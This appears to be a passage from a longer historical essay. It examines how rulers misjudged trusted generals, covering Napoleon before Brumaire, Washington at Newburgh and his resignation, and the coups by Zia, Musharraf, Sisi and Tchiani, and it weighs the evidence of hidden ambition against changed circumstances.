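In September 1795 the government struck Bonaparte, a 26-year-old artillery general from Corsica, off its list of active generals because he had refused a posting in western France. Three weeks later royalist-backed rebels marched on the National Convention, the assembly that governed the country. Paul Barras, the deputy in charge of its defence, needed someone who could handle cannon and turned to Bonaparte, whose guns helped break the attack on 5 October. He soon commanded all the troops in and around Paris. His superiors now knew that he was capable and would fire on the Republic's enemies, but they had learned much less about his ambition, since a general without a post had good reason to serve whoever offered him one.

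In March 1796 the Directory, the five-man executive that had replaced the Convention's government, gave Napoleon command of the Army of Italy. The army was badly supplied and on a secondary front, so the appointment didn't look dangerous. Within two months he had won enough battles to defy the Directors. When they proposed to split his command with an older general, François Kellermann, he offered to resign, and they dropped the idea. His victories were also bringing in money they badly needed. Late that year they sent General Henri Clarke to Italy, partly to report on him. Clarke, who later became Napoleon's minister of war, wrote back that Napoleon seemed attached to the Republic and had no ambition beyond keeping the reputation he had won. Like Prats when he vouched for Pinochet, Clarke was judging a colleague by what that colleague let him see.

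In 1797 Bonaparte began to behave like a ruler. In April he signed preliminary peace terms with Austria without waiting for the Directory's authorised negotiator, and he then organised new republics in northern Italy. He produced his own newspaper and circulated it in France as well as among his troops. According to Rapport (1998), in *Napoleon's Rise to Power*, Bonaparte also made sure he got the credit when Austria signed a full peace in October. The Directors disliked parts of that treaty but ratified it because most French people wanted the war to end.

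The Directors also owed Bonaparte a favour. That spring voters had sent 182 royalists to the legislature. On 14 July Bonaparte issued a proclamation to his soldiers in which, according to Tikhanov Library's *Napoleon Bonaparte*, he warned the royalists' club in Paris that he was getting ready to cross the Alps and march on the capital to protect the constitution. On 4 September, or 18 Fructidor in the republican calendar, three of the five Directors ordered troops under a general Bonaparte had sent them to arrest the other two Directors and more than fifty deputies. Fructidor was a self-coup, since sitting leaders ordered it. The Directors had used soldiers in politics with Bonaparte's help, so they could not claim to be unaware that he would do so too. Rapport argues that the generals were protecting their own rank and wealth as well as the Republic, and that nobody could be sure their interests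 would always match the government's.

Soon afterwards Talleyrand, the foreign minister, and Emmanuel Sieyès, the Revolution's best-known constitutional theorist, sounded Bonaparte out about changing the constitution. Bonaparte favoured a much stronger executive, and said so that September in a letter he asked Talleyrand to show only to Sieyès. But he probably thought it was too early for a coup, so his caution in 1797 is hardly evidence of loyalty.

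The case for Napoleon's early ambition can rest on his unauthorised peace terms, his newspaper and his proclamation, which all date from 1797 and were all known to the Directors. Two later books make his ambition sound fully formed by 1797, but neither is good evidence of what he wanted at the time. In memoirs published in 1858, the diplomat Miot de Melito recalled Bonaparte asking him in 1797 whether he supposed that Bonaparte won victories in Italy to make the lawyers of the Directory great, but Miot wrote knowing what Napoleon went on to do. Emmanuel de Las Cases, who recorded Napoleon's conversation in exile on St Helena, has him say that he first imagined a decisive political role for himself after the battle of Lodi in May 1796, but by the time of his exile Napoleon had a reputation to protect.

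In 1798 Bonaparte took an army to Egypt. Rapport thinks the Directors may have encouraged the expedition to get him out of Paris, though Bonaparte may also have wanted to keep his distance from a regime he expected to collapse. The campaign was a military disaster, but the scholars he took with him caught the public's imagination, and because he was away, he escaped blame for French defeats in Europe. In August 1799 he left his army behind and sailed home. The Directors had written to recall him, but their letter had not reached him, so as far as he knew he was leaving without orders. A stronger government might have put him on trial, but the Directors could hardly punish the only general whom the public thought undefeated. People turned out to cheer him at Avignon on his way to Paris.

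### Sieyès looks for a general

Sieyès joined the Directory in the spring of 1799 intending to replace it. He wanted a government strong enough to protect property owners from the Jacobins, the radical left, without bringing back the king. Amending the constitution legally would have taken at least nine years, so he planned a coup instead. Politicians would resign or vote to abolish the regime, under pressure from soldiers stationed nearby. For this he needed a general, whom he called his "sword".

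Sieyès's first choice was Barthélemy Joubert, who had helped him force out two Directors in June by hinting that he would send in his troops. World History Encyclopedia's *Coup of 18 Brumaire* describes how Sieyès and Talleyrand got Joubert command of the Army of Italy in early August so that he could win a few more victories before the coup. Joubert died at the battle of Novi on 15 August, days after he arrived.

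Sieyès then considered the other candidates. Jean-Baptiste Jourdan refused to help but promised not to interfere. Pinochet seems to have made roughly the same promise before he agreed to lead. Jean Bernadotte, the war minister, was too close to the Jacobins. After they approached him in September, Sieyès announced that he had accepted Bernadotte's resignation, although Bernadotte had never offered it. Jean-Victor Moreau was reluctant to enter politics. According to World History Encyclopedia, Sieyès was visiting Moreau in early October when he heard that Bonaparte had landed in France.

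Sieyès had doubts about Bonaparte. Napoleon & Empire's *18 Brumaire Year VIII (November 9, 1799)* describes Bonaparte as too ambitious to accept a secondary role, and says that Sieyès hesitated until 30 October before agreeing to receive him. History Today's *Napoleon takes Power in France* says that Sieyès "totally underestimated" him. Both accounts could be true, because Sieyès could have recognised Bonaparte's ambition and still thought that a share of power would satisfy it.

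The way Sieyès searched also made this outcome more likely. Generals who had scruples about a coup or no taste for politics dropped out when he approached them, so the longer he looked, the more likely he was to end up with a man who wanted power for himself. He also needed a general famous enough to impress both soldiers and the public, and such a general would have his own following. With Joubert, he had tried to avoid this problem by arranging the victories himself, so that Joubert would owe part of his fame to Sieyès. Joubert might have turned on him too, but he would have started from a weaker position than Napoleon, who had already conquered Italy.

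### The coup of 18 and 19 Brumaire

On the morning of 9 November 1799 (18 Brumaire), conspirators in the upper house told their colleagues that the Jacobins were about to attack the Republic. The frightened house voted to move the whole legislature to Saint-Cloud, outside Paris, and put Bonaparte in charge of its safety. Sieyès and his ally Roger-Ducos resigned from the Directory. Barras, who could see troops in the gardens below his office, quickly resigned too, which left the executive without a quorum. One of the two remaining Directors escaped, and Moreau, who had been reluctant to join the plot, held the other prisoner.

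The next day, while the deputies debated, Bonaparte began to lose his nerve and walked into the upper house with an escort of grenadiers. A deputy asked him about the constitution, and he answered that they had destroyed it themselves, on 18 Fructidor and twice more since. In the lower house angry deputies surrounded him, and some called for a vote to outlaw him. His soldiers got him out with blood on his face. His brother Lucien, who was presiding, slipped outside and told the legislature's guards that deputies with daggers were terrorising the rest. Lucien took a sword and swore to run Bonaparte through if he proved a traitor. Grenadiers then cleared the hall, and deputies climbed out of the windows.

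Bonaparte didn't yet have decisive power that afternoon. If the guards had believed the deputies instead of Lucien, he might well have ended the day as a prisoner. But the near failure strengthened his position against Sieyès, who had meant to use the soldiers only as a threat. Sieyès now needed Bonaparte more because the coup depended on the soldiers, and they obeyed Bonaparte.

The conspirators set up a provisional government of three supposedly equal consuls, Sieyès, Roger-Ducos and Bonaparte. Roger-Ducos told Bonaparte that he, Bonaparte, had the right to preside. Sieyès tried to write equality between the consuls into the new constitution and failed. On 13 December Bonaparte became First Consul, with nearly all executive power except the right to make war and peace. Sieyès turned down the second position because he would not serve as Bonaparte's "aide-de-camp". Lentz reckons in *Le 18-Brumaire*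 (1997) that Bonaparte had sole control of the executive within six weeks of the coup.

Rapport thinks a dictatorship was still far from certain at this stage. Bonaparte built one through plebiscites and the Senate, whose members he appointed and which could interpret the constitution for him. The official count on the new constitution was about three million votes in favour and 1,562 against, but his government had inflated the first figure. In 1802, with France at peace, the Senate offered him another ten years. He then held a plebiscite on whether he should be consul for life, and voters agreed by a similar margin. In 1804, after the police broke up a royalist plot against him, the Senate made him hereditary emperor.

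By this time Napoleon's aim was obvious. The senators went along with it partly because he had appointed them. He had also brought order, and people who had bought church land during the Revolution feared losing it if he died and the monarchy returned.

### Whether anyone trusted him

Bonaparte does not fit the pattern of the trusted officer well. The Directors had some confidence in him in 1796, and Clarke's report probably strengthened it. After 1797 they and Sieyès used him because they needed a winning general, and they hoped that distance, flattery or a share of power would contain him. Allende misjudged Pinochet's character, whereas the French politicians had a fair idea of Bonaparte's but wrongly thought they could manage him.

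Concealed intent therefore explains little about his career. Changed circumstances explain the timing of the coup better, because the defeats of 1799 and the Directory's own coups had left the regime with few defenders. His demands also rose with his power, from keeping an army to himself in 1796 to making himself emperor eight years later. He therefore looks like a much better example than Pinochet of a man changed by power, although a general who had always wanted as much as he could get would have made the same demands. Deciding between these explanations would require honest private evidence from before 1796, when he had little power that could have changed him.

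Napoleon's conduct under limited power was a good guide to what came later. He had ignored the Directory's instructions in Italy and left his army behind in Egypt, and at Saint-Cloud he ignored Sieyès's plan too.

### Washington's emergency powers

Congress first gave Washington exceptional powers in December 1776, after the British drove his army across New Jersey and Congress fled from Philadelphia to Baltimore. On 20 December he warned that ten more days would put an end to the army, and asked for authority to act without consulting Congress on every matter. He admitted that such powers might seem too dangerous to give anyone, and added, "I have no lust after power." *Washington's "Dictatorial Powers"*, an encyclopedia entry revised by the historian Harold Selesky, prints the resolution Congress passed a week later. The resolution allowed him for six months to raise sixteen more infantry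 battalions, appoint and dismiss officers below the rank of brigadier general, take supplies at a reasonable price from people who refused to sell, and arrest anyone who would not accept the Continental currency.

A letter of the time in the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 5* describes the whole military department as "put into [Washington's] Hand for six Months". Selesky argues that "dictatorial" is too strong a word, since Congress could end the grant early and criticized Washington when he ordered people who had accepted British protection to give up their papers or move behind British lines. Congress briefly gave him similar powers in the autumn of 1777, and he used them sparingly.

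Washington's return of these powers proves little, because they expired and he had no means of keeping them. In December 1776 he could barely hold together an army to fight the British, let alone one to fight Congress. How he used the powers is better evidence. Historians have criticised him for taking too few provisions from New Jersey farmers who were profiting from the war while his own men went short. An ambitious general might also have held back to keep Congress's confidence, but he would have had a strong reason to feed his troops and win their gratitude.

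In May 1782 Colonel Lewis Nicola wrote to Washington with a plan that many writers have described as the offer of a crown, though historians disagree about whether Nicola meant it that way. In his reply, the *Letter from George Washington to Lewis Nicola*, Washington wrote that nothing in the war had given him "more painful sensations" than learning that such ideas existed in the army. He promised to keep the matter to himself unless it went further. He also had two aides certify his copy of the letter, so he wanted proof of what he had said. The letter is good evidence of the reputation he wanted, but Nicola had no army to offer him, so he gave up nothing by refusing.

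### The Newburgh affair

By the winter of 1782 to 1783 the fighting was almost over, and the officers camped near Newburgh, New York, feared going home poor. Congress had promised them half pay for life in 1780, but it had no power to tax. In December the officers sent General Alexander McDougall to Philadelphia to ask for a lump sum instead. The historian Huenemoerder describes how politicians who wanted a stronger central government, among them the finance superintendent Robert Morris and the congressman Alexander Hamilton, saw the officers' anger as a way to win Congress a tax of its own. McDougall urged General Henry Knox to have the army declare that it would not disband until Congress settled the army's claims. Knox refused. In February Hamilton suggested that Washington guide the army's discontent, and Washington answered that he would not use the army to threaten the civil government.

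On 10 March an anonymous letter went round the camp. Major John Armstrong, a 24-year-old aide to Washington's former rival General Horatio Gates, had written it. He told the officers to appeal to the government's fears instead of its justice. If peace came, he wrote, they could refuse to disband, and if the war went on, they could leave the country to defend itself. He also called them to a meeting the next day.

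Washington forbade the meeting but called another for 15 March, and let the officers think he would stay away. Then he walked in and read them a speech, *The Newburgh Address*, in which he called the anonymous summons "subversive of all order and discipline" and promised to do everything he could to get them their money. He then had to put on his glasses to read a congressman's letter aloud, and told the officers he had gone grey and almost blind in their service. Some of them wept. A week later, Congress voted them five years' full pay.

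Historians disagree about how close the officers came to mutiny. Kohn's *The inside history of the Newburgh conspiracy* (1970) argued that Hamilton, Robert Morris and his assistant Gouverneur Morris, having failed in Congress, turned to a group of hot-headed young officers around Gates. He thought they meant to start a mutiny and then make sure that someone put it down. Paul David Nelson and C. Edward Skeen doubted that the politicians had started the trouble or that anyone had seriously proposed a coup. All three historians often relied on the same few documents but interpreted them differently. For example, Gates wrote in June 1783 that the aim had been to put pressure on Congress, which Nelson took as a frank account and Kohn as an attempt to conceal what Gates had done.

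In *A Crisis of Peace*, Head (2019) questions the word "conspiracy" because people in the eighteenth century tended to see a design behind every event. He found that officers and politicians wanted the same tax and worked together to get it. In an interview, From the Desk's *George Washington and the Newburgh Conspiracy*, he calls this politics. Mielke's (2019) review of the book adds that, judging by his private letters, Gates mostly wanted to go home to his sick wife. American Heritage's *Newburgh Conspiracy*, however, calls the officers' meeting mutiny.

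Washington's letters contain evidence on both sides of the question of how serious the danger was. On 12 March he wrote to Joseph Jones, a Virginia congressman, that the army had been "apparently extremely quiet" until four days earlier, while rumours of dangerous plots were already going round Philadelphia. That supports the historians who think people in Philadelphia exaggerated the danger. Yet he told Hamilton that he had had to rescue the officers from a "gulf of civil horror". He was also pressing Congress for their pay at the time, and a frightened Congress was more likely to find the money.

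The officers were divided over Armstrong's letter. Timothy Pickering, the quartermaster general, reported wide praise for it, but one of Washington's aides thought only a handful of men liked it. Two days after the first letter, Armstrong wrote a second defending himself, and Head infers that Armstrong had met more criticism than he expected.

### Whether the army could have taken power

Even Kohn didn't think a coup was realistic or likely, or that Hamilton and the Morrises wanted one. In his letter, Armstrong threatened that the army would leave Congress undefended or stay together until Congress paid it. Either would have been mutiny, but it would not have replaced the government. Most of the army's roughly 10,000 men in the Hudson Highlands were ordinary soldiers who, according to Head, wanted to go home and did not want to fight for their officers' pensions.

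In June 1783 a few hundred unpaid soldiers surrounded Congress's meeting place in Philadelphia and frightened it into moving to Princeton. The mutiny collapsed within days, but even a better-led one would have gained its leaders little, because Congress could not tax and the states held most of the power. A military ruler would have had to collect money from thirteen state governments, each with its own militia. The British had just failed to control the same country with a larger army and a navy. In France the Directory already had a central administration and a large conscript army, and most people disliked the regime or didn't care what happened to it. Whoever took over in Paris could expect the rest of the country to follow, and after Brumaire it mostly did.

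How much we can conclude from Washington's refusal depends on how likely a coup was to succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a principled general would always refuse to lead a coup, while an ambitious one would refuse 95 percent of the time if it looked hopeless and 30 percent of the time if it looked promising. The principled general is then only about 1.05 times as likely as the ambitious one to refuse a hopeless coup, so that refusal is weak evidence of principle. He is more than three times as likely to refuse a promising one. Schneider and Prats refused when a coup had a real chance of success, so on this count their refusals are better evidence than Washington's.

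Napoleon made much the same argument about himself. According to Las Cases, he said on St Helena that in America he would gladly have been a Washington, and would have deserved little credit for it, but that Washington could not have acted the same way in a France divided at home and facing invasion. As a deposed emperor, Napoleon had a motive to believe this. He was probably right that there was less power to seize in America, but that doesn't explain why he needed to be consul for life in 1802, when France was at peace and the Senate had already offered him ten more years.

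Washington also had a much more practical option at Newburgh than a coup. He could have let the officers send their ultimatum, or stayed at headquarters and said nothing. Either would have put pressure on Congress to pay men he thought deserved it, at little risk to himself, and Hamilton had more or less invited him to try. Instead he spoke to the angry officers in person and risked his standing with them by vouching for Congress's good faith. This is harder to explain as careful ambition than his answer to Nicola, though he already had the country's admiration and had a good deal to lose from a mutiny under his command.

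### The resignation

Washington resigned his commission before Congress on 23 December 1783. In *Cincinnatus Reborn*, McDonald quotes a Maryland congressman who remembered that all the spectators wept. In its reply, Congress praised Washington for "invariably regarding the rights of the civil power" throughout the war. The painter Benjamin West later reported that George III had called Washington the greatest character of the age for giving up power, but West is the only source for the remark.

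By then most of the army had gone home, leaving a small force at West Point and a few frontier posts, so Washington was giving up a title but very little military power. He also gained by resigning. He admired Cincinnatus, the Roman who left his farm to save the republic and then went back to it, and according to the American Battlefield Trust's *1783*, he set out to follow that example. Hillman, in *Resignation of Military Commission*, notes that resigning won Washington immense respect, and that he was later the unanimous choice for president of both the Constitutional Convention and the United States. Resigning would therefore also have served a patient man who wanted high office very well. Still, someone who wants to be admired for giving up power is fairly safe to trust with it, as long as the public keeps admiring people who give it up.

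Bonaparte knew the value of Washington's example. In *Men on Horseback*, Bell describes him exalting Washington while building a very different kind of rule. As First Consul, Bonaparte ordered public mourning for Washington in February 1800, three months after the Brumaire coup.

Washington's departure from the presidency in 1797 is better evidence of restraint than his resignation in 1783, because this time he gave up an office he could have kept. No law limited him to two terms, and he would probably have won a third without needing soldiers. Leaving was partly a relief, though, since he was 65, tired, and sick of attacks in the newspapers.

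## Commanders picked for loyalty in Pakistan, Egypt and Niger

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, the prime minister of Pakistan, had a freer choice than Sieyès, who needed a famous general and so could not choose a modest one. When his army chief retired in February 1976, Bhutto picked the most junior of eight lieutenant generals, Mohammad Zia-ul-Haq, who seemed pious, humble and free of ambition. Zia overthrew him sixteen months later. Nawaz Sharif in Pakistan, Mohamed Morsi in Egypt and Mohamed Bazoum in Niger later lost power to commanders they also had some reason to think were safe. There is little good evidence that any of these four generals had planned a coup for years. There is much better evidence that two of them, Pervez Musharraf and Abdourahamane Tchiani, acted because they were about to lose their posts, or thought they were.

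### Zia-ul-Haq, 1976 to 1977

Almost everyone Bhutto consulted advised him against appointing Zia, according to a barrister's study of Zia's early career in the Pakistani journal Criterion Quarterly. The retiring army chief, Tikka Khan, recommended two other generals. Bhutto never fully explained his choice, but the barrister infers some likely reasons. Zia was a refugee from East Punjab and an Arain, a community with little weight in the officer corps, so Bhutto thought Zia would have no following of his own. Zia's piety set him apart from Ayub Khan and Yahya Khan, two worldly commanders who had ruled the country. His meekness suggested he would let a prime minister interfere in promotions.

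Bhutto failed to see that Pakistani soldiers obey the army chief whatever his background, so the post itself gave Zia the support he had lacked.

Zia had worked hard at seeming loyal. In 1973 he presided over the court martial of officers who had plotted against the government, and he briefed Bhutto on it every day, often bypassing his own chief. He told Bhutto that he had to give the maximum sentence to men who conspired against "my Prime Minister". When Bhutto stayed in Multan, where Zia held a command, Zia called on him one evening just to report that he had checked the security of the lodgings himself. He also swore loyalty on the Quran. According to General Naseerullah Babar's account in the newspaper Dawn, this happened in 1975 after Zia had inspected a tank, but another account places it in a party leader's house. Zia gave up very little by making these gestures, as Pinochet did with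 his attentions to Allende's ministers.

Zia's service record was more informative, and it included complaints from two superiors. In 1970 he was acting head of a Pakistani team that was supposed only to train and rebuild Jordan's army. When Syrian troops crossed the border to help Palestinian fighters against King Hussein, Zia took charge of a retreating Jordanian division, or at least advised it in battle. His superior wanted him court-martialled, but General Gul Hasan, a friend at headquarters, talked President Yahya Khan out of it. In Multan his next superior wrote an adverse report on him for ignoring the chain of command.

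Each time, Zia had gone around the officer directly above him, and in Jordan he had done a king a great service. Bhutto apparently took his conduct there as proof that Zia would do anything for the ruler he served, but the barrister, judging with hindsight, thinks it showed how far Zia would go to advance his own career. If the barrister is right, Bhutto reduced his influence over Zia by promoting him, because the army had no higher post to offer.

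In March 1977 the opposition accused Bhutto of rigging a general election, and four months of protest followed, during which the army had to police riots. On 20 June Zia warned Bhutto that the unrest could damage the army's discipline and divide its ranks. According to General Khalid Mahmood Arif, whose account Dawn also reports, the corps commanders told Bhutto that they might have to use a "military option" if the politicians failed to settle. On 4 July opposition leaders rejected a compromise that their own negotiators had accepted, and that night the army arrested the leaders of both sides.

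The CIA's *National Intelligence Bulletin* for 5 July 1977 described Zia as "among the most reluctant" of the generals. It said he owed his position to Bhutto and might well have acted under pressure from his subordinates. Yet the army was well prepared. Zia had asked Lieutenant General Faiz Ali Chishti, the corps commander in Rawalpindi, to plan a takeover, which they called Operation Fairplay. As Chishti set out at about a quarter past midnight, Zia told him, "Murshid, don't get me killed!", using a word for a spiritual guide. Chishti returned two hours later and reported that he had succeeded.

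Both accounts could be true. Generals who were policing riots and expected the talks to fail had good reason to prepare, and a reluctant commander could approve a plan he hoped never to use. The date Zia ordered the plan matters more than the plan itself. An order before the disputed election would be strong evidence that he meant to take power all along, but one in June could have been ordinary caution.

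The CIA's judgement has the advantage of having been made at the time, but its analysts also expected a group of senior officers to make the decisions and thought the generals probably did not want a long period of military rule, whereas Zia ruled for eleven years. Still, *Career Soldier Zia Became One of Asia's Canniest Political Leaders*, an obituary in the Los Angeles Times, gives a similar account. It reports that a group of junior officers persuaded Zia that using troops against rioters threatened the army's unity, and that he went on calling Bhutto "sir" after deposing him. Arif also recalled warning Bhutto, after a meeting on 3 July, that the army might take over. Generals with a long-hidden plan would have had little reason to warn their target.

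Pressure from colleagues and changed circumstances together explain the coup well enough, but not why Zia stayed in power. He promised to restore civilian rule within 90 days, but he put Bhutto on trial for conspiracy to murder, had him hanged in April 1979 and was still in office when he died in a plane explosion in 1988. Power may have changed what he wanted. He also had reason to fear giving it up, because Bhutto had put an article into the constitution that makes overthrowing it high treason, and could have used it against Zia after winning a new election. This kind of fear might make a general who seized power reluctantly hold on to it as firmly as an ambitious one.

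A reporter who had interviewed Zia several times found it "hard not to believe what he is saying at the time he says it". Zia may well have believed what he said too, including his promise to hold elections within 90 days.

### Musharraf, 1998 to 1999

Nawaz Sharif made a similar choice in October 1998, when he promoted Pervez Musharraf to army chief over more senior men. The previous chief, Jehangir Karamat, had just resigned after angering Sharif by proposing a national security council that would give the generals a formal say in policy. Musharraf's family had moved from Delhi to Karachi when India was partitioned, and most senior officers were Punjabi or Pashtun, so Sharif apparently expected him to have no following in the army, as Bhutto had expected of Zia.

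Within months Musharraf gave Sharif reason to distrust him. In early 1999 Pakistani troops crossed the line dividing Kashmir and occupied heights near Kargil, on the Indian side. In July, under American pressure, Sharif agreed to pull them back. He later said the army had never properly told him about the operation, but Musharraf insisted it had. If Sharif was right, Musharraf had already started a war without his government's informed consent, which was a clearer warning than anything Pinochet did before August 1973.

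On 12 October 1999, while Musharraf was flying home from Sri Lanka, Sharif announced Musharraf's retirement and named the intelligence chief, Ziauddin Butt, as his successor. The authorities refused to let Musharraf's plane land at Karachi. Senior generals would not accept Butt, and while Musharraf was still in the air they sent troops to the prime minister's house and the state television station. They also took over Karachi airport in time for the plane to land with little fuel left.

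The generals moved too quickly to have been improvising. Shahid Aziz, who directed military operations at the time, later wrote that Musharraf had agreed with a few colleagues before the trip that they would take over if Sharif tried to dismiss him. By this account, Musharraf might have served out his term if Sharif had left him in his post. His colleagues had also seen one army chief leave a year earlier and did not want a prime minister to force out another.

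Of the four explanations, changed circumstances fits best, and the change was the threat to Musharraf's post. But a ruler who tries to dismiss a general usually distrusts him already, so some generals who rebel when dismissed would have rebelled anyway. Rumours of a coup had circulated for weeks, and in September the United States had publicly warned against any unconstitutional change of government in Pakistan. Sharif's attempt to dismiss Musharraf explains why the coup came on 12 October, but it is weaker evidence that Musharraf would otherwise have stayed loyal.

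He remained in power until 2008, when he resigned to avoid impeachment.

### Sisi, 2012 to 2013

Mohamed Morsi, the Muslim Brotherhood's candidate, won Egypt's presidency in June 2012, but the generals who had governed since Hosni Mubarak's fall still held much of the power. In August, a week after gunmen killed sixteen soldiers in Sinai, Morsi retired the defence minister, Field Marshal Mohamed Hussein Tantawi, and replaced him with Abdel Fattah el-Sisi, the head of military intelligence. Sisi, who was 57, owed Morsi his promotion over older generals, and was so openly devout that some Egyptians took him for a Brotherhood sympathiser.

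For several months Morsi's choice of Sisi seemed sound. The constitution of December 2012 reserved the defence ministry for officers and kept the army's budget largely outside parliament's control, so the army had less to fear from Morsi than it had expected. In May 2013, when some of Morsi's opponents were calling for the army to step in, Sisi publicly warned that sending troops into the streets could set Egypt back by decades. Pinochet had given similar warnings. Both men were probably sincere, but they were judging the consequences of intervention, and a general can revise that judgement when he thinks the consequences have changed.

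In November 2012 Morsi issued a decree putting his decisions beyond the courts' reach, which united much of the opposition against him. A campaign called Tamarod, or "rebellion", collected signatures demanding an early election. Enormous crowds filled Egyptian cities on 30 June 2013. The next day Sisi gave the politicians 48 hours to resolve the crisis, and on 3 July he removed Morsi.

Explaining the coup by changed circumstances assumes that Sisi had no part in making the crisis. In recordings leaked in 2015, officers close to him appear to discuss drawing on money from the United Arab Emirates in an account for Tamarod. Egyptian officials called the recordings fake. If they are genuine, the army was paying for some of the protest it said it was responding to. Sisi also told an interviewer after the coup that he had informed Morsi as early as February that Morsi's project was finished. His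 account is weak evidence, because by then he had a strong reason to present the coup as the end of a long series of fair warnings.

Dismissal was less of a factor in Sisi's coup than in Musharraf's. Some accounts given after the coup say Morsi's aides were looking for someone to replace Sisi, but Morsi had not tried to remove him.

Sisi said in 2013 that he had no wish to rule. He won the presidency in 2014 with an official 97 percent of the vote, and in 2019 his government amended the constitution so that he could stay in office until 2030. As with Pinochet, there is much clearer evidence of his ambition from after the coup than from before it.

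Bhutto and Morsi seem to have been right that Zia and Sisi were sincerely religious, but they were wrong to think that a devout officer would also be obedient.

### Tchiani, 2011 to 2023

Zia, Musharraf and Sisi each overthrew the man who had promoted him within seventeen months of the promotion. General Abdourahamane Tchiani commanded Niger's presidential guard for twelve years, under two presidents, before he overthrew the second. He had joined the army as an ordinary soldier and risen through the ranks, serving as a peacekeeper in Ivory Coast, Darfur and the Democratic Republic of Congo. In the BBC's *Niger's coup leader General Tchiani*, the analyst Paul Melly describes him as a private man with no obvious political connections, whom even the presidents he protected did not know very well.

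Mahamadou Issoufou, who became president in 2011, put Tchiani in charge of the presidential guard that year and later made him a general. Issoufou wanted protection from the rest of the army. *Niger Coup Underscores Dangers of Presidential Guards* (2023), an article in the US Africa Command magazine ADF, quotes an official who said Issoufou ordered Tchiani to turn the guard into a "powerful machine" with sophisticated weapons. The guard became the best-equipped force in the capital, Niamey, and the president's home stood inside its base.

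Issoufou stepped down in 2021 after two terms, and his long-standing ally Mohamed Bazoum won the election to succeed him. Bazoum kept Tchiani on, though perhaps not by choice. The Nigerien scholar Rahmane Idrissa told France 24 that Bazoum had had Tchiani and the guard forced on him, but wrote in New Left Review's *Rule by Junta* that Bazoum trusted Tchiani firmly. Bazoum may have accepted Tchiani reluctantly and come to trust him later, since he slept inside the guard's base and had a strong motive to believe in its commander.

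Two days before Bazoum's inauguration, members of the air force tried to seize the presidential palace. Janes, a defence publisher, reports that Tchiani's men beat them in a firefight. Tchiani put down another attempt in 2022, according to a profile carried by the US broadcaster VOA.

This was better evidence of loyalty than Zia's oaths, because Tchiani had a real opportunity to betray Bazoum in March 2021. He could have joined the rebels, or let them kill or capture Bazoum and then taken power himself as the man who restored order. Instead he risked his life and his unit for the president-elect.

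But a commander who cared only about his own position would also have fought. Rebels who took the palace would have wanted their own man to command the guard, and Tchiani could reasonably expect Bazoum to be grateful. His conduct in 2021 is therefore some evidence that he was not waiting for any opening to seize power, but much weaker evidence that he was loyal rather than willing to defend any president as long as that president kept him in his job.

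Idrissa reports that Tchiani may have invented some of the plots he foiled. Lieutenant Ousmane Awal Hambaly, a member of the guard, came under suspicion over a plot against Issoufou in 2011. The authorities dropped the case and released him in 2012, then tried him over another plot in 2015. At that trial he said Tchiani had baited him into planning a coup. By then, Idrissa writes, Tchiani was known for inventing plots and then foiling them to make himself indispensable. Hambaly had an obvious reason to blame someone else, and Idrissa warns that public opinion in Niger relies heavily on rumour. If the story is true, Tchiani fabricated some of the best evidence of his loyalty. The attack of March 2021 is harder to explain this way because it ended in a gunfight with another service.

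Tchiani waited twelve years, which is evidence against the idea that he was looking for an opportunity from the start. The strength of that evidence depends on how often he had a good one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a disloyal commander had a good opportunity for a coup in one year out of five and always took it. The probability of his going twelve years without acting would be 0.8^12, or about 7 percent. If good opportunities came in only one year out of twenty, the probability would be about 54 percent, and twelve quiet years would be very weak evidence of loyalty.

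Tchiani could have detained a president in any of those years, or at least once he had built up the guard. Keeping power was harder, because the rest of the army had to accept the coup. He could not count on that under Issoufou, and the July 2023 coup nearly failed for lack of it. On the morning after he detained Bazoum, a government adviser still put the balance of power at "50-50", according to Janes. The twelve years are therefore fair evidence that he was not waiting for just any opening, but weaker evidence that he was not waiting for the army's support.

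Before the coup, Bazoum had begun to assert himself. He looked into the guard's budget and, according to ADF, cut its numbers from 2,000 to about 700, although another report put its strength at 2,000 when the coup began. In the spring of 2023 he removed the armed forces' chief of staff, General Salifou Mody, and named him ambassador to the United Arab Emirates. He then signed a decree retiring six more generals. Tchiani stopped attending the president's ceremonies and sent his deputy instead.

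People close to Bazoum told the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, that a decree removing Tchiani was also imminent. Crisis Group's *The Attempted Coup in Niger* (2023) concludes that this seems to have set off the coup. Other sources agree that Tchiani faced removal but differ on the timing. One told AFP that the cabinet was due to choose his successor on the Monday before the coup. A source in Africa Confidential's *A coup foretold but not averted* (2023) gave the date as 27 July, the day after the coup began.

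In an interview with the magazine *Jeune Afrique*, cited by Idrissa, Bazoum denied the rumour that he had been about to discharge Tchiani. Tchiani was holding him prisoner at the time, and Bazoum may have hoped to calm his captor or to avoid looking responsible for his own downfall. Even if the decree did not exist, Tchiani had the same reason to act if he believed the rumour.

Two people who knew the plotters' thinking told Reuters that Tchiani had sounded out a few commanders before the coup. They said he waited until many of the troops in Niamey had left for Diffa, twenty hours away by road, for Independence Day celebrations on 3 August. Reuters interviewed fifteen security officials, politicians and Western officials for the account, which became VOA's *Analysts*.

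Lisa Tschörner, a researcher on the Sahel, by contrast describes it in *D'un pôle de stabilité à une zone de crise* (2024) as probably an ad hoc revolt by the guard over its own interests, which became a successful coup only when the army and much of the public supported it. Africa Confidential likewise reports that it began like a limited mutiny and that Tchiani at first acted alone. Issoufou, who tried to mediate, told Bazoum that Tchiani was having a "mood swing".

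These accounts probably differ by only a matter of weeks. A man who learns that he is about to lose his job might speak quietly to two or three colleagues and choose a day when the capital is short of troops. Such planning fits a commander reacting to a threat, and nothing in the Reuters account suggests he had the idea in 2011 or 2021.

On the morning of 26 July Bazoum saw that soldiers of the guard had surrounded his house. He went to a safe room and waited several hours for a rescue, but none came. The National Guard, a separate force, took up positions around the compound, while the heads of the other services met at a barracks and debated whether to attack. They decided against it because they feared that Nigerien units would fight each other and that the president would be killed. That night ten officers from almost every service announced on television that they had removed Bazoum.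 The army command endorsed them the next day, in a statement that still called Bazoum president of the republic.

Pressure from colleagues therefore explains the other commanders' conduct much better than it explains Tchiani's. Like Pinochet in September 1973, they had to either join a coup or fight it, and they joined. Tchiani also had encouraging precedents. Crisis Group points out that in Niger's coups of 1999 and 2010, too, one part of the military took power and the rest then supported it to avoid bloodshed. Mody helped win over the other commanders. He had a grievance against Bazoum, who had appointed him ambassador abroad, but he had never left Niger to take up the post.

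Tchiani told the country he had seized power because security was getting worse. In its *Fact Sheet* (2023), the conflict monitor ACLED counted 39 percent fewer incidents of political violence in the first half of 2023 than in the previous six months, and 49 percent fewer attacks on civilians. According to Crisis Group, Mody and other military leaders had credited Bazoum with the improvement only a few months before the coup.

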